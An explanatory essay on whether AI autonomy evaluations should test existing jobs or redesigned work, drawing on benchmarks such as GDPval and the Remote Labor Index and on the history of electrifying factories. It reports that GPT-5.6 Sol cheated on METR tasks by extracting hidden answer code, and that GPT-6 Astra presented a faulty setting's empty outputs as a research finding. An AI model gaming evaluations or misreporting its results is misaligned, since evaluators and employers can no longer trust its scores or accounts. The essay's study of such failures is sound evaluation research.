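# Should AI autonomy evaluations test existing human jobs or redesigned work?

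## What autonomy evaluations are, and how jobs, tasks and workflows differ

An autonomy evaluation tests how much an AI system can do towards a goal without a person directing each step. The system is usually an agent, which is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. A tester gives the agent a goal and a working environment, lets it run, and grades the results. In an exam-style test, by contrast, a model answers a question once and the tester compares the answer with a key.

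Many autonomy evaluations use assignments taken from human jobs. The agent receives the request and files that an accountant or a programmer would receive, and the grader judges whether the result would pass as that person's work. Earlier technologies such as electricity often produced gains only after firms had rebuilt work around them. If the same is true of AI, a test modelled on today's jobs could misjudge both what AI can do and what harm it can cause.

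### Who runs these tests, and what for

METR, a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, is one of the main outside testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. AI developers cooperated in most of them, though METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's help. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers also test their own models, and university groups publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules.

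A kit that METR released in March 2024 shows what an autonomy evaluation consists of. It contained a set of tasks, each with an estimate of how long a qualified human would need. The longest take an experienced person a week. The kit also included a protocol for turning the results into an overall score and guidance on "elicitation", which means correcting a model's easily fixable failures during testing so that the score does not understate its ability. METR conceded that the tasks were only loosely tied to particular dangers. They measured something closer to general professional skill in engineering and research.

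Testers can use estimates of how long tasks take people to express a model's autonomy as one number, its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes half the time. AISI uses time horizons for hacking tasks because they show trends, but calls them inexact predictors. AI struggles with some tasks that take people little time, and it easily completes others that people find hard.

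One use of the results is economic forecasting. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper introducing OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, argues that statistics on adoption and growth lag behind the technology. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so testing ability directly can give an earlier signal.

Autonomy evaluations are also used to judge whether a model is dangerous. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it considered whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The time horizon was of little help because the model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.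 With cheating counted as failure, METR estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. With cheating counted as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR trusted neither estimate, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold and would not enable fully automated AI research. Even a reliable time horizon would not have shown directly whether the model could automate research, because the suite consists of separate software tasks rather than the whole research process.

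### One invoice, cut up several ways

A *step* is the smallest action worth naming, such as comparing the quantity on a supplier's invoice with the quantity on the order. A *task* is a group of steps that produces a result someone can check. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a US government job profile, includes the task "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information." A *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one person. The same profile has 28 tasks, which also include payroll, bank deposits and answering the telephone.

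A *role* is someone's part in a piece of work, meaning what they may decide and whom they answer to. The clerk who prepares a payment and the manager who approves it have different roles in handling the same invoice. A *workflow* is the ordered series of steps, hand-offs and checks by which an organisation turns inputs into a result. The workflow for this invoice runs from the purchase order to the money arriving in the supplier's account. It spans several people's jobs, and each of those people also works in other workflows.

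None of these boundaries is natural. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, note that compiling a table of figures from a set of reports can be the end of an analysis or a check during an audit. Drawing on older studies of how people work, they argue that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools and roles change. Writing a grant review from a prepared dossier is different work from writing one after searching a whole archive, because somebody has already selected the evidence in the dossier.

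*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how Ford changed the boundaries of invoice work in the 1980s. More than 500 people worked in the company's North American accounts payable department. For each order, they received a copy of the order from the purchasing department, a receiving document from the staff who took in the goods, and an invoice from the supplier. Clerks had to match 14 items of data across the three documents before they could pay, and they spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Ford first planned to keep the process, add computers and cut the staff by about 20%. Then its managers saw that Mazda, admittedly a smaller company, ran accounts payable with five people.

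The new process had no invoices. Purchasing entered each order in a shared database. When goods arrived, a clerk at the receiving dock checked them against the database and either accepted them or sent them back. The computer then matched three items between the order and the receipt and prepared the cheque. Hammer reports that headcount fell by 75% where Ford introduced this process. He ran a consulting firm and was arguing for this kind of overhaul, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is clear why the work shrank. Most of the old job was resolving mismatches between documents, and the new workflow produced far fewer documents to reconcile.

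A redesign can keep much of the work while replacing the jobs that divided it up. Mutual Benefit Life, an insurer in the same article, had passed each application through as many as 30 steps and 19 people. It then gave the whole sequence to a single "case manager" supported by software, and typical turnaround fell from 5–25 days to 2–5 days.

If a tester had assessed a computer system on the Ford clerk's job before the change, the test would have been full of mismatched papers, and a system that could not investigate them would have failed. A fairly simple database made most of that work unnecessary, but Ford also had to get its suppliers to stop sending invoices and its dock staff to take on a new check. A test of the software could not have shown whether the company would manage either.

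### How lists of jobs became material for AI tests

The profile of bookkeeping clerks comes from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network. The US Department of Labor launched it in 1998 for purposes such as career guidance, re-employment counselling and workforce development, according to *A database for a changing economy*, a review of the system. By its own description, O\*NET profiles more than 900 occupations and holds over 19,000 task statements. It links these to about 2,000 detailed work activities and, at the broadest level, 41 general ones. Survey respondents rate each task's importance to the occupation on a five-point scale. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people write for AI agents, describes O\*NET as still the most widely used source for analysing occupations task by task.

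Economists took it up because it suits the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform, and a job as a bundle of those tasks. In this model, new technology changes which tasks people do by taking over some and creating others.

Researchers had already used O\*NET to estimate which occupations machine learning might affect. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would cut the time a person needs for each of the database's tasks and activities. By these judgements, a language model alone could make about 15% of US workers' tasks significantly faster at the same quality, and software built on top of the models would raise that share to between 47% and 56%. These were judgements about potential, and nobody watched a model do the work. Still, the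 gap between the two estimates suggests that a model's effect on work depends heavily on the software around it.

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models have the traits of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads its users to invent further things, as the steam engine did. Firms usually need new business procedures to realise its full potential, and these take time and money to discover.

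Researchers then moved from rating tasks to testing AI on them. To choose occupations for GDPval, OpenAI's researchers used a language model to label O\*NET tasks as digital or not, then kept high-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and similar scores, were digital. Professionals then wrote test assignments and classified them against the O\*NET tasks for their own occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds assignments for 36 occupations beyond GDPval's 44. *JobBench* (2026) differs in that it selects work that experts want to hand over, whereas GDPval selects by economic value.

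O\*NET gives testers a common vocabulary and some protection against picking only the tasks a model does well. But tests based on it also inherit older ways of organizing work. The bookkeeping profile still includes "Compare computer printouts to manually maintained journals to determine if they match", a task that exists only where a firm keeps two sets of records. The database's managers update it every quarter, but updates can only reflect changes that employers have already made to jobs.

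### Where the benchmarks cluster

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market to see how much of its work they cover. They built two trees from O\*NET. One divides work by field, from 23 job families down to occupations and single tasks, and the other divides it by skill, using O\*NET's work activities. They attached official figures on employment and pay to the branches. They then drew tasks from large, repetitive benchmarks in small batches until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. Finally, they gave the language model GPT-5 each task's instructions with a tree and asked it to name every branch that applied.

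People checked a sample of the results, but the exact procedure is unclear. The paper's main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, while its appendix describes three annotators and 20 tasks from each benchmark. Agreement was roughly nine in ten in both accounts, which is good enough to support the broad pattern.

Benchmark tasks cluster in computer and mathematical occupations, which hold 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work as digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. The skills tested are concentrated in getting information and working with computers, and largely omit interaction with other people. The researchers attribute this to convenience, because test designers prefer work that they can specify in a few sentences and verify automatically. They also acknowledge that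 software can perform tasks in many other fields, so programming tests may be relevant to more work than the employment figure implies.

The same study offers a measure of autonomy that does without human hours, which, the researchers argue, mix the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who did it. They count the steps in a task instead. If SR(*k*) is an agent's success rate on tasks of *k* steps, and *H* is the success rate that a user requires, then

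Autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* },

the largest number of steps at which the agent is still reliable enough. Success fell sharply as steps increased, even in software engineering. For a task beyond an agent's limit, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into simpler ones. Anyone who takes that advice has started to redesign the workflow.

Their map, however, leaves out redesigned work. They built both trees only from human occupations, so a benchmark scores well on coverage if it resembles the current labour market. Even a perfectly representative set of tests could miss a process like Ford's, in which the task being tested had disappeared.

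### What a tester holds fixed

Evaluation designers must hold something fixed so that results can be compared. For the supplier's invoice, a tester could fix the *job*. The agent gets the clerk's papers and has to match them with each other as well as the clerk is expected to. This is a role-based test, which takes its tasks, inputs and standard of success from an existing human job.

A tester could instead fix the *goal*, such as paying suppliers the right amount, on time, for goods that actually arrived. Designers can then choose the steps, hand-offs and checks, and if they do so with AI in mind, the result is a redesigned workflow. However, two designs may reach the goal by such different routes that it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to either.

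The tester could also fix the *team* in a human–AI team test, for example by having a clerk and an AI system work together and scoring their joint output. Changing who takes part can change the result even when the work stays much the same. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, generated workplace scenarios from O\*NET tasks and ran an agent on them alone and then, with some information withheld, alongside a simulated user. With the user, the agent completed more of the workflow, but it made more errors in using tools and more claims that the tools' output did not support. The simulated user was the same AI model as the agent, so the experiment is weak evidence about work with real colleagues. It does show that how well an AI system does the work depends on who else takes part, so the tester has to specify this.

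Evaluators therefore need to decide whether to hold the job, the goal or the team fixed when forecasting economic effects, and which to hold fixed when judging danger. They also need to know how well a score obtained with one of these fixed can predict what happens when an organisation changes it.

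## The case for testing AI in existing human roles

Testers who evaluate AI in an existing job already have most of what they need. People have done the work before, so testers have a finished product to compare against, a record of how long it took and often a price. People in the same trade can grade the result. Ministers and personnel managers can also understand the score, because they know roughly what an accountant does even if they know nothing about AI.

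To test AI in redesigned work, the tester would first have to invent a new workflow, and a poor result might only mean that the workflow was badly designed. If two laboratories designed different workflows, their scores would be hard to compare. Some AI companies also define their capability thresholds in terms of human jobs, so scores from tests of existing roles are easy to apply to those thresholds.

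Existing jobs are also where AI would probably displace people first, since an employer who wants to save money this year will look at work it already pays for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, surveyed US workers with the polling firm Ipsos. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. According to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, the most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading documents at 5.7% and record-keeping at 5.3%. These are single tasks, which is far from replacing whole jobs. People who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. A move beyond that would point to larger disruption in the labour market, and existing jobs are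 a sensible place to watch for it.

### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the disruption could come quickly. He expected that by about 2027 companies would take on AI like a new remote employee, add it to the team's chat and software, and leave it to work on a project alone for weeks. Weaker AI systems take a lot of tedious work to integrate into a business. Companies could skip most of that work with a drop-in worker, an AI system that could take over a remote employee's job with no change to the organisation around it, because they already know how to bring in new employees. Firms might therefore still be struggling to integrate the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic gains could come in a sudden jump.

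If this is right, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to AI. A drop-in AI worker would fit into firms as they are, so its effects would depend mainly on how fast companies could buy it. Testing AI in existing roles would then be the natural way to get early warning of those effects.

Others have since made similar arguments. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length of software task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They project that, if the trend carries over to real work, AI will be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a gradual version of automation in which people keep a task until AI's output is good enough and then hand it over. Epoch's staff have partly done this with basic charts,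 because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, worries that AI's ability to do office work will improve much faster than the economy can create new jobs and train people for them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports a theory similar to Aschenbrenner's, in which automation comes later than expected but faster.

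However, a drop-in worker by definition requires no reorganisation of the work. No one has observed this in an AI system, and current tests could not reveal it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional work and concluded that even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. People would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. That is a change in how the work is organised, so AI systems might reach the top scores on these benchmarks well before a true drop-in worker exists.

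### How the main tests work

Four tests come up repeatedly in this debate. They differ in how close they stay to a real job.

| Test | Source of tasks | Human baseline | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations devise them | An expert's finished file, about 7 hours' work | Experts who compare the two files | Share of tasks on which AI wins or ties |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | The file the freelancer delivered, about 29 hours' work | People judging as a reasonable client would | Share of projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
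| TheAgentCompany | Researchers write them for a simulated software firm | The score uses none | A script with checkpoints | Share of tasks completed |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks made for testing | Time that experts needed | Automatic scoring | Length of task that AI completes half the time |

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. These professionals produced 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. It receives a client's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and prepares a quote. An expert then chooses between the model's file and the professional's or calls it a tie.

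In February 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a headline score of 74%. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties in the score because some tasks leave little room to improve on a good human answer. The split is still worth checking, because another setting of the same model scored 71% but won only 50% of its comparisons.

More recent scores on the public tasks are higher but harder to trust. Mercor, a company that also builds its own benchmark of professional work, ran models on the public tasks and on an extended set that it keeps private. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on the extended set. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks, the lowest of the top five models, but 65.3% on the extended set, the highest. If the extended set were only harder, all five models should have dropped by similar amounts and kept roughly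 the same order. The change in order suggests that some models had gained from seeing the public tasks, or very similar ones, during training, though a comparison of five models is only weak evidence of this.

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on the platform Upwork, rather than on invented assignments. In one project, a client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone, and the agent has to deliver a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. The projects lean towards design, video, architecture and audio because human judges have to be able to see or hear the result.

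When the index launched in 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and earned $1,720, according to Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Clients had paid about $600 per project on average, so the whole collection was worth roughly $144,000. Manus earned about 1.2% of that total for completing 2.5% of the projects, so the ones it completed were cheaper than average. Of all failed submissions, 45.6% were below professional quality, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that broke off early or empty folders.

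Scores have since risen fast, with the best agent going from 6 acceptable projects to about 99 in about a year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Hinchcliffe reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Real prices make it possible to estimate when an agent is worth using. Suppose a client lets an AI agent try each project and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. Let *p* be the agent's chance of producing acceptable work, *c* the freelancer's fee, *a* the cost of running the agent and *v* the cost of checking what it made. The client saves money when

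*p* × *c* > *a* + *v*.

The July testers capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. With *p* at 15.8% and *c* at $600, the left side is about $95, so a run that used the full budget would lose money even if checking cost nothing. At 41.3%, the left side is about $248, which leaves $98 for checking. These figures are rough, because many runs cost less than the cap and an agent that mostly succeeds on cheap projects saves less than the average fee implies. But they show that an agent can pay for itself while failing most of the time, if somebody can check its work cheaply.

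Cost also matters when deciding which jobs to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, as GDPval does, because many tasks are not worth the price of a frontier model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking where the best models will matter most, but would be poor for predicting how many clerks will lose their jobs to cheaper models.

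RLI is also good evidence for the value of human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace them and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched theirs. But the judge was far too lenient on two newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and AI judges struggle with the same software that AI workers do.

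Unlike freelancers, who can often work from a brief, employees usually have to find things out from other people. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tests this in a small simulated software company, where the agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages colleagues played by other language models. A script awards partial credit at checkpoints. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help, mostly the simpler ones. That agent is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the design covers a part of office work that GDPval and RLI leave out. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) adds a large set of tools made for agents to the same simulated firm, a first step away from testing agents on tools meant for people.

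**METR's time horizon.** Experts first do each task so that METR knows how long it takes a person. Agents then attempt it several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In a simple version,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. Someone who needs 80% reliability has to settle for tasks of length *H* × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the horizon, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on two-hour tasks.

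By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes in 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or roughly 91 times o3's horizon. Reaching a month-long horizon would take six and a half doublings, or just under four years at one doubling every seven months, which fits their forecast of month-long tasks within five years.

The most capable models are now nearing the limit of what the test can measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains that researchers who fit the trend have a rule to exclude models whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was already not far below that. A ten-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can run unattended for ten hours, though people misread it that way.

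A single scale of human hours makes very different tasks comparable, but it may only work for software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time is a good guide to how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI, though the pattern bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on RLI and found that success did not fall as projects got longer. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly and the models still can't, while the models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A computer can also score all of METR's tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that training by trial and error works best on such tasks. A horizon measured on them could easily exceed what the same model manages in a job where success is harder to define.

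### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has come closest to testing AI in an actual job, because it used its own staff's work. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in February 2026, when a senior researcher gave AI agents a few of his regular tasks. The agents failed every task. Epoch then collected more of its routine work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and wrote a rubric for each task from the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

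In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. The models tended to earn their points on the easier items. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

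Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor but not an employee, so the same work can pass or fail depending on which human role sets the standard.

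The trial improves on an ordinary benchmark because models had to gather context and use tools much as the staff do, and the graders knew how they would have used the result. However, one small research organisation judged the work by its own taste. Epoch also removed the basic chart task once Fable 5.1 could do it, so a total failure on the remaining tasks partly reflects that selection. A count of the tasks that Epoch has stopped testing because AI now does them would be a useful second score.

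### Is a role score a lower bound?

Supporters of role-based tests can accept that firms will eventually rebuild their work around AI and still say that a role score sets a floor. The reasoning is simple. Let *V*(*w*) be what an organisation gains from an AI system in workflow *w*, after paying for any change to its existing workflow *w*₀. The organisation can always leave things as they are, so its best option is at least as good as the existing one:

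max *V*(*w*) ≥ *V*(*w*₀).

This is correct if the test measures *V*(*w*₀), but in practice the tester measures a simplified copy of the existing workflow. The floor is lower than it needs to be if the copy is harder for AI than the real job could be, and the score may not be a floor if the copy is easier.

There are good reasons to think scores are often too low. Agents on RLI have to operate design programs that people control with a mouse, which is one of the things agents do worst. The first RLI runs also allowed only one hour per project and had little of the relevant software installed. Photoshop would not run on the test machines, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. But the time limit and missing software do not fully explain the low scores. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the testers extended the time limit and added software.

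Missing context can also lower a score. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they received more context, reasoned for longer or had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task. In the July RLI runs, a second agent reviewed each file as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results. Few freelancers have someone reviewing every draft, so the testers had already started to reorganise the work inside the role, even though the client's brief and the deliverable stayed the same.

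Hand-offs are harder to judge. Some RLI submissions failed because source files were missing, which might not matter to a firm that had no later use for them. But a client who needs a 3D model to make a ring cannot use a picture of the ring instead. Deciding whether such a failure shows a flaw in the test requires knowing what the next person in the process needs.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot do something. The best agent scored 2.5% on RLI, which is consistent with AI being useless for design work but also with it being very useful to a studio that worked differently. This matters more for safety than for forecasting jobs, because an economist can make some use of a lower bound on what AI can do, while a developer who wants to say that a model is not dangerous needs an upper bound.

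Scores can also be too high, mainly because the tests simplify the work. GDPval and RLI give the agent everything it needs in one message, while real clients change their minds, leave things out and answer questions. Both omit the company policies, half-finished files and office strategy that an employee must keep in mind, though this matters less for RLI because freelance projects come with less background than office work. About 5% of GDPval tasks also have the model write as if on a past date, such as a forecast for the energy market in early 2025, so it can now look up what happened.

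Leaving colleagues out of a test can make the work harder or easier than it would be in the real job. Colleagues can give the agent facts it lacks, but they can also give it wrong ones or need an answer quickly. TheAgentCompany simulates some of this, but its colleagues are language models and are probably more patient than real ones.

Accountability also differs between a test and a firm. In a test, an expert examines every piece of work, often alongside a good human version, and a mistake loses one mark. In a firm, nobody has the right answer to compare with, so someone has to decide whether to trust the work and take the blame if it is wrong. In GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment, for example, Epoch's graders noticed that the empty answers came from a bad setting, but a busy manager who read only the write-up could have passed on a false finding. A score that leaves out the cost of catching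 such errors overstates what the employer gains.

It is hard to say which of these errors is larger, because scores vary so much between roles. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.5% on the public GDPval tasks and 8.3% on RLI. Both tests compare AI with professionals' work and provide a complete brief, so neater task descriptions cannot be the main reason for the gap. RLI's projects are longer and involve far more sound, video and 3D design. Either score mostly reflects which jobs the testers picked, so neither measures AI's ability to do jobs in general.

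Those jobs are also changing while the tests stay the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients now ask for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. RLI drew its projects from the same platform before 2026, so its scores compare AI with freelancers on the kind of work clients ordered then. Some of those clients may now be ordering different work.

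## The case for redesigned work from the history of electricity and computers

A role-based test assumes that the work stays roughly the same while AI takes over part of it. Electricity is the best-known case where that assumption failed. American manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883, but their productivity surged only in the 1920s, as more of them rebuilt their factories around electricity.

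### How factories electrified

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traces the change through the engineering journals and debates of the time. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or even the whole factory.

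At first, owners replaced only the engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but power still reached the looms the same way.

During the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could then shut down an idle department and put related machines in the same shop. Electricity had also begun to change buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from one central shaft. The saving on power itself was small. Factories with group drive typically used 20–25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs,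 so even at the top of both ranges the saving was just 0.75% of the total.

The last step, called unit drive, was to put a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the manufacturing steps, so materials travelled less. With no shafts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. Machines also ran at steadier speeds. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and owners with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so the average gain was probably smaller.

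Unit drive could look like a poor purchase to a buyer who considered only the cost of power. Each machine needed a motor big enough for its own heaviest load, so a factory often had to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive required. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had required several times the power of shafts and belts.

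Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how little the spread of motors alone reveals about their effect:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

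The motors' share rose slightly more between 1909 and 1919 than in the following decade. Yet output per hour grew by 12% in the first period and 72% in the second, and output per unit of capital fell until 1919. This pattern fits Devine's conclusion that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. He inferred the date from textbooks, machine designs and the growth of power companies, because nobody had collected figures on which drive system factories used.

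Owners had good reasons to wait. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption largely to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity from power companies did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Machine makers still designed their products to be driven by belts, which led one engineer in 1904 to call for a complete redesign of machine tools.

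The surge had other causes besides electricity. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers also became choosier about whom they hired, and Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading. Britain's factories were about as electrified as America's by the end of the 1930s, but their total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with 5.3% in America in the 1920s. David and Wright argue that electrification and the new labour practices reinforced each other, so it would be wrong to credit the whole American gain to better factory layouts.

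### What a test of the motor would have shown in 1900

Suppose an evaluator in 1900 had tested the electric motor at the steam engine's job of turning a factory's main shaft, comparing fuel costs, breakdowns and steadiness of speed. In a small workshop the motor would usually have won, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. In a large mill without cheap water power nearby, steam would probably have been cheaper. The engineer Louis Bell had reached roughly these conclusions in 1891. The looms would have produced about as much cloth as before, and the evaluator would have reported that motors were a modest improvement for some factories.

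That report would have been right about the benefit of swapping one engine for another but badly wrong about what motors could do for manufacturing. More careful measurement would not have corrected the error, because the larger gains came from moving the machines, which stayed in place during the test.

The evaluator could have run a better test without foreseeing the factories of the 1920s, for example by rearranging one workshop around unit drive and comparing its output with that of a similar workshop that kept its shafts. The manufacturers in Crocker's summary had made rougher comparisons of this kind by 1901. The trial might still have understated the eventual gain, because it would have had to use machine tools built for belts.

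The evaluator could also have examined the properties of motors that turning a shaft does not require. Motors can be small, they work wherever a wire can reach, and each can start and stop independently. Devine attributes most of electricity's value in production to this flexibility. AI systems also have properties that a role-based test leaves unused. For instance, a firm can run many copies at once, but the test usually requires only one worker's output. A list of such properties can show where to look for a better design, but someone has to build the design to find out what it is worth.

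### Why redesign matters more as a technology improves

The economic historian Paul David made the story of the electric motor famous among economists in 1990, when many of them were puzzled that businesses had bought so many computers with so little visible effect on productivity. Ford's accounts payable department is a small example of the redesign that was missing. Changing the process there saved far more work than adding computers to the old one would have.

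In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built a theory of general-purpose technologies around this pattern. They describe such technologies, in a passage that David and Wright quote, as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". Their central idea, innovational complementarities, is that a better general-purpose technology makes its users' own inventions more valuable. Electric motors made it worthwhile to think about factory layout, and cheap computer chips made it worthwhile to invent devices that contained them.

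A simple version of the idea shows why it matters for testing. Let *V*(*t*, *r*) be the value a firm gets from a technology of quality *t* after an amount of redesign *r*. Quality and redesign are complements if

∂²*V* / ∂*t* ∂*r* > 0,

which says that each improvement in the technology is worth more to a firm that has redesigned more. It follows that the difference *V*(*t*, *r*) − *V*(*t*, 0) grows as *t* rises. A role-based test holds *r* at zero. If AI has this property, such tests could be fairly accurate for weak models and still miss more and more of the value as models improve. The theory gives no estimate of the size of the gap, and whether AI has the property is an empirical question. Demirer, Horton and colleagues, who model work as a sequence of linked steps, also expect the larger effects of AI to come from reorganising production.

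Complementarity also helps explain the delay. Toolmakers had little reason to design machines for motors while few factories used unit drive, and factories had less reason to adopt unit drive while machines were made for belts.

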